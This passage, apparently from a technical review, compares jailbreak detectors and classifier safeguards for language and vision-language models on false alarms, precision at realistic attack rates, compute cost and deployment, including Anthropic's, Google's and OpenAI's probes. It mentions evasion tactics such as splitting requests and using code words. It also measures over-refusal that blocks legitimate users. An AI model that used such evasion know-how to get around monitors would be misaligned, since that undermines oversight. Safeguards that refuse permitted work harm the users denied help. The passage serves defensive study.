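On LLaVA, JDJN flagged OR-Bench prompts about 20 times as often as ordinary text prompts. Gan and colleagues describe their test sets as benign or predominantly benign, so some of these flags may have been correct. They also found a few false alarms among the ordinary text prompts. For example, JDJN sometimes flagged a request to list key events of the Second World War, probably because war-related ideas activate some of the same neurons as harmful requests.

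Gan and colleagues defend the result by saying that GPT-4 and Gemini refuse more than 90% of OR-Bench prompts, so JDJN's rate is comparatively low. They also regard the two sets as stress tests of deliberately difficult cases, and mainly want to avoid disrupting everyday use.

The comparison with GPT-4 and Gemini is a weak defence. A detector works in addition to the model's own refusals, so it can only increase the number of harmless requests that go unanswered. A false alarm makes no difference if the model already refuses the prompt, but if a newer model has learned to answer it, the detector blocks that answer.

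The argument about everyday use is stronger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 2% of harmless requests resemble OR-Bench and the rest resemble ordinary text prompts. JDJN's overall FPR on LLaVA would then be

0.02 × 39% + 0.98 × 1.9% = 2.6%

which is only slightly above 1.9%. But the sensitive 2% of requests would account for about 30% of the false alarms. Most users would notice little, while a nurse asking about overdoses or a teacher preparing a lesson on terrorism would run into refusals regularly.

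MTK did much better on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench. At a threshold where it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged only 2% of these. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B, which takes only text, so the result does not show how MTK would handle a harmless question about a picture of a weapon. The reference examples may explain the low rate. MTK's reference set for vision-language models includes 50 harmless requests that look alarming, and if the text version has similar ones, a new request of this kind would be close to harmless examples. JDJN had no such examples in its harmless training data, so adding some might lower its FPR as well.

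Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks. Developers face a similar trade-off when they train models to refuse less. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, note that methods for reducing over-refusal in text models typically also make them worse at rejecting harmful requests.

### A million requests with a thousand attacks

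Most of the tests described so far use similar numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. In real use, attacks are probably much rarer, which makes even a low FPR expensive. If a share π of all requests are attacks, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an operator receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. In Liang and colleagues' January test on LLaVA, LoD had an average TPR of 0.487 at an FPR of 1%. At those rates it would catch 487 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms. The next table adds LoD at its usual threshold, and KCD and MCD at the rates that Hua and colleagues measured on LLaVA:

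| Detector | TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD, strict threshold | 48.7% | 1% | 487 | 9,990 | 4.6% |
| LoD, usual threshold | nearly 100% | 10% | about 1,000 | 99,900 | 1.0% |
| KCD | 94.1% | 10.1% | 941 | 100,899 | 0.9% |
| MCD | 97.2% | 15.2% | 972 | 151,848 | 0.6% |

The rows show how many harmless requests each detector would flag, but they come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank LoD against KCD and MCD. Moving LoD from the strict threshold to the usual one would catch about 500 more attacks and raise about 90,000 more false alarms, or roughly 175 for each extra attack caught.

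The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. At the strict threshold, a third of LoD's flags would be correct if attacks made up 1% of requests instead of 0.1%, but only about one in 200 would be correct if they made up 0.01%.

If 1,000 of every million requests are attacks, LoD would have to keep its TPR of 0.487 at an FPR of about 0.05% for half of its flags to be correct. That is one false alarm in roughly 2,000 harmless requests. The tests in these papers are too small to establish such a rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 400 harmless inputs, its true FPR could plausibly be as high as 0.75%. To show with the same confidence that the FPR is below 0.05%, a test would need about 6,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, and those inputs would have to resemble what users send.

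Another option is to look for signs of attacks in a whole batch of requests instead of judging each one. One reason to do this, according to *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026), is that harmless traffic dilutes attacks. The paper's method tests whether the hidden states of a batch differ from those of an attack-free reference set. On a set of jailbreaks for a text model, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

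The LoD figures show why a batch of requests can be informative even when single flags are not. With no attacks, a million requests would produce about 10,000 flags at an FPR of 1%, and chance would typically change that number by about 100. With 1,000 attacks, the total would be about 10,480, an increase far too large to be chance. The operator would know that something had changed, although fewer than one flag in 20 would come from an attack. But this works only if the harmless requests stay the same. If a new group of users raised the FPR from 1% to 1.05%, that would add about 500 flags, about as many as the 1,000 attacks did.

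## What detection costs to run and where it can be deployed

Most requests are harmless, so a detector spends nearly all its computing time on requests that needed no checking. How much time it uses depends mainly on whether it makes the protected model generate more text. Each token of an answer needs its own pass through the model, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes in sequence. A detector may also need to compute gradients, run other models, use more memory or be refitted for each new model.

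### The work each method does

| Detector | Work for each request | Access to the protected model | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Eight full answers | Answers only | Check the threshold |
| ECSO | One short verdict; after a flag, a caption and a second answer | Answers only | None |
| MirrorCheck | One caption and one generated picture | Answers only | Check the threshold |
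| CIDER | Up to 350 denoising steps | None | None |
| JailDAM | CLIP vectors for image and text, a small autoencoder | None | None |
| SafeCLIP | Comparison with 40 descriptions; after a flag, a longer prompt | CLIP's summary of the image | None if the model uses the same encoder |
| GradSafe | One pass over the input and one gradient computation | Weights and gradients | Compute the reference gradients again |
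| HiddenDetect | One pass, then word scores at selected layers | Hidden states and unembedding matrix | Choose words and layers again |
| LoD | One pass, one linear classifier per layer, a small autoencoder | Hidden states | Refit both components |
| JDJN | One pass and one linear classifier | Hidden states; gradients for fitting | Find the neurons and train the classifier again |
| MTK | One pass, then distances to 600 references at every layer | Hidden states | Collect the references' hidden states and refit the forest |
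| KCD and MCD | One pass, a small network, distances to examples | Hidden states | Choose a layer and retrain the network |
| SALLIE | One pass, then a search for similar examples at several layers | Hidden states | Collect new reference examples and reset the threshold |

### Measured running times

Liang and colleagues timed six detectors on an NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). These are the average times per input, in seconds:

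| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GradSafe | 0.85 | 0.87 (four GPUs) | 1.08 |
| CIDER | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| MirrorCheck | 1.99 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| JailGuard | 15.22 | 21.24 | 16.39 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe used about 3.5 GPU-seconds per input, more than five times LoD's 0.62. Its running time was close to LoD's, but it ran on four GPUs.

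LoD's speed advantage over HiddenDetect on LLaVA probably comes more from software than from method. Both need one pass over the input. HiddenDetect then computes word scores at 14 layers, which takes roughly 2 billion multiplications, fewer than the 7 billion or so that the model needs for every token it processes.

Gan and colleagues timed JDJN and three other detectors on FigStep attacks and also measured how long the model takes to answer without a detector. They report that a single A800 server was enough for their experiments. The times are again in seconds:

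| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| JDJN | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| CIDER | 5.42 | 3.02 |
| Answer without a detector | 12.08 | 4.29 |
| ECSO | 15.12 | 5.36 |
| JailGuard | 84.27 | 31.25 |

JailGuard took 15 seconds on LLaVA in the first study and 84 seconds in the second. Longer answers could explain much of the increase, since FigStep's prompt is a request to fill in a list. But CIDER, which does not use the model's answers, also took six times as long in the second study, so the hardware or software must have differed too. Times can be compared only within each study.

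If a harmless request takes as long to answer as these attacks did, running JDJN as a separate pass before the answer would add about 8% (1.02/12.08) to the answer time on LLaVA. JailGuard would add about seven times the answer time (84.27/12.08). Processing JailGuard's eight copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not remove the extra computation. ECSO takes 25% longer than an undefended answer on both models.

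JDJN's 8% overhead is based on a long answer. If the user asks a yes-or-no question about a picture, processing the input takes most of the time, so a separate detection pass could nearly double the response time.

### Sharing the model's own pass

An operator can build a hidden-state detector into the serving software, where it adds very little work because it uses hidden states that the model already computes. LoD's layer classifiers have about 131,000 weights for a 32-layer model like LLaVA, compared with about 7 billion in the model. MTK's distance calculations take roughly 80 million multiplications per request, or about 1% of the work of processing a single token.

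Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, make a similar estimate for a linear classifier that uses hidden states from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. The linear classifier needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

Detecting an attack early also saves the time the model would have spent answering it. Gan and colleagues point out that JDJN handles attacks faster than having no defence, because it rejects them after about one second instead of letting the model write for 12. Across all traffic, a separate pass at these speeds saves time only if the detector rejects more than about 8% of requests. If it rejects 0.1%, the average saving is about 0.01 seconds per request, against 1.02 seconds of added work. Sharing the model's pass therefore saves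 much more time overall than early rejection does.

### Memory and refitting

GradSafe needs the most memory of the methods that use internal signals. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, as much as the model's weights. Computing the gradient also requires storing intermediate results for every token, and a large picture can produce thousands of tokens. Liang and colleagues used four GPUs for Qwen2.5-VL because the method needed so much memory.

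LoD needs far less. If the software temporarily keeps every hidden state for an input of T tokens, with L layers, d numbers per hidden state and b bytes per number, the memory required is

T × L × d × b

Storing the hidden states of 1,000 tokens at every layer of a model like LLaVA takes 1,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 megabytes. Once LoD has extracted the last position's hidden states, it needs to keep only those, which take up a quarter of a megabyte. MTK also has to store its 600 references permanently, which takes about 160 megabytes for a model of this size.

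Refitting LoD for a new model is quick. Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers in 12 seconds and the autoencoder in 2 seconds. At the speeds above, running the model on the roughly 800 training and validation inputs would add a few minutes. It is likely to take longer to find harmless requests that resemble the operator's own traffic, which are needed to set the threshold correctly.

After a small model update, a developer may be able to reuse the neurons JDJN has already selected instead of searching again. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to operate software and repeated the search at seven layers. Between 81% and 94% of the neurons they found had also been selected in the original model. After safety training against FigStep, the search found only about half as many neurons, again mostly ones from the original set. However, these comparisons don't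 measure how many attacks the old detector would still catch.

### Who can use which detector

GradSafe, HiddenDetect, LoD, JDJN, MTK, KCD, MCD and SALLIE all need white-box access. A model's developer has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. A company that uses a closed model through an API can check only the model's inputs and outputs.

That leaves such a customer with JailGuard, ECSO, MirrorCheck, CIDER, JailDAM or a separate guard model. JailGuard is a poor choice because the customer would have to pay for eight extra answers per request. ECSO usually needs one short extra call, but it relies on the closed model to detect harm in its own answers. CIDER and JailDAM need no calls to the protected model. Limited access also affects accuracy, since JailGuard, MirrorCheck and CIDER did little better than guessing in Liang and colleagues' tests.

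A customer could also run a small open model on the same inputs and apply a hidden-state detector to that model, which would take one extra pass per request. But the small model might fail to decode a visual cipher that the closed model can read, and then its hidden states might show no sign of harm.

The detector studies used open models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. On larger models, a linear classifier should need even less compute relative to the model. Its own compute grows with the number of layers times the length of a hidden state, while the model's grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of that length. Accuracy is harder to predict. Liang and colleagues warn that LoD's results depend on the model it protects, and that the detector may need changes if the model's architecture or safety training changes substantially.

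### Guard models that process images

A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 accepts text together with several images and can run on a single GPU. It has 12 billion parameters, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Most of the models in the detector studies are smaller, so checking a request with Llama Guard 4 would take more computation than those models use to process the input. The added computation would be modest compared with that of a much larger model.

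Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on answers from language models, using its own test set:

| Input to the model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 61% | 9% |

The test measured violations of a content policy, not jailbreaks, so these rates are not comparable with those of LoD or JDJN. Still, missing 59% of violations in the single-image test is a serious weakness for a model meant to protect other models.

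Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on labelled safe and unsafe content to recognise categories of harm, such as violent crime or hate. The training data had about three text-only examples for each one that included images. Meta warns that adversarial attacks may bypass Llama Guard 4 and recommends a separate model for detecting attacks in prompts.

An operator can use a guard model to check requests, answers or both. Checking requests stops harmful ones before the model answers them, while checking answers lets the guard intervene only when the model fails to respond safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests reduced violations more than checking answers did, but it also led to more refusals.

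Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a smaller guard model for images, with 4 billion parameters. The *ShieldGemma model card* describes an internal test set with about 500 examples per category of harm, which is too few to measure a false positive rate far below 1%.

For an operator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes closest to detection without attack data. The operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether content violates it. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* cautions that this can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

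### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers for a few especially dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The developers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and prohibited content, generated synthetic training examples from it, and added altered versions of these examples and many harmless texts. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

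The successor, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, has two stages. A linear classifier, or probe, monitors the protected model's hidden states while it answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the request and answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Examining the request and the answer together helps detect requests that attackers split into harmless-looking pieces and answers that use code words. For example, an answer about "food flavourings" may look harmless unless the classifier also has the request that defined the term.

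The saving comes from using the expensive classifier rarely. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share e of requests goes to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. A probe used as the first stage needs almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

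The table compares their systems. The computing cost is relative to their version of the earlier design with separate classifiers for requests and answers:

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
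| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% in computing overhead. It presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version it replaced, so its main advantages are that it uses less compute and resists attacks better.

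A refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the false positive rates in the studies of vision-language models, but the classifiers Cunningham and colleagues built have a narrower task. They target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues also had attack data. They tested the probe only on exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) whose work was not used in training, which implies that they trained on exchanges from other red-teamers. For the earlier two-stage version, they set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of examples in internal red-teaming datasets.

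Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe use text, so their results provide little evidence about requests hidden in images.

### Probes at Google and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better still. The probe classified the clear cases, and the language model classified only requests whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. One such combination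 was more accurate than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost.

Probes that average their scores over all tokens had trouble with long inputs. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token input score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99, so the probe passes the input. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs uses the highest-scoring token instead and would score this input 5. LoD and JDJN avoid this problem if they use only the last position, but they then depend on the model carrying the relevant information there.

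Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmful cyber requests and used existing jailbreaks and automated attacks only for testing, which makes the probes the closest industry counterpart to detectors such as LoD. They conclude that jailbreaks remain a problem for the probes and that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

OpenAI also uses hidden states. According to its *Path to Astra*, it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6. It also improved the system's coverage of jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming, so known attacks helped shape these safeguards too.

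OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a separate multimodal model that monitors the company's image generator. The monitor checks all text and images that go into the tool, then checks the finished picture before the user receives it. A violation at either point blocks the result. The system is deployed, but it protects image generation rather than a model that answers questions about images.

### What a system can do after a flag

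Refusing a flagged request is the simplest response and saves the most computing time, but a wrongly flagged user gets no answer. A second check on flagged requests makes a high false positive rate in the first stage more acceptable. Anthropic's probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, but the complete system refused only 0.05%.

LoD could serve as a first stage in the same way. At its usual threshold, it flags about 10% of harmless requests and catches nearly all attacks. If a second check cleared 99% of the harmless requests that LoD flagged, about 0.1% of harmless requests would be refused. But the second check also has to recognise the attacks. If it caught only 41% of them, as Llama Guard 4 did in the single-image test, the combined system would catch at most 41%.

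Another option is to answer with a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 5, which could give less help to someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would affect many legitimate users. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

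Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Up to 5% of sessions may therefore have been affected, but this figure is not comparable with a refusal rate per request because one session can contain many requests.

The effect is much larger for specialists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The safeguards diverted the rest to the weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and it passed 17.6% of them. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

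Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. As of September, the model's classifiers still blocked some harmless requests, though they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

An operator can also send flags to human reviewers, but this works only at low volumes. At its strict threshold, LoD would raise roughly 10,500 flags in a million requests, which would take a reviewer about 175 hours at one minute per flag. A system that flagged 0.05% of requests would need about eight hours of review. Human review is also too slow to decide whether a waiting user gets an answer, so it is more useful for finding accounts that repeatedly send suspicious requests. OpenAI combines its immediate checks with this kind of later analysis and is more cautious with accounts it considers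 higher risk.
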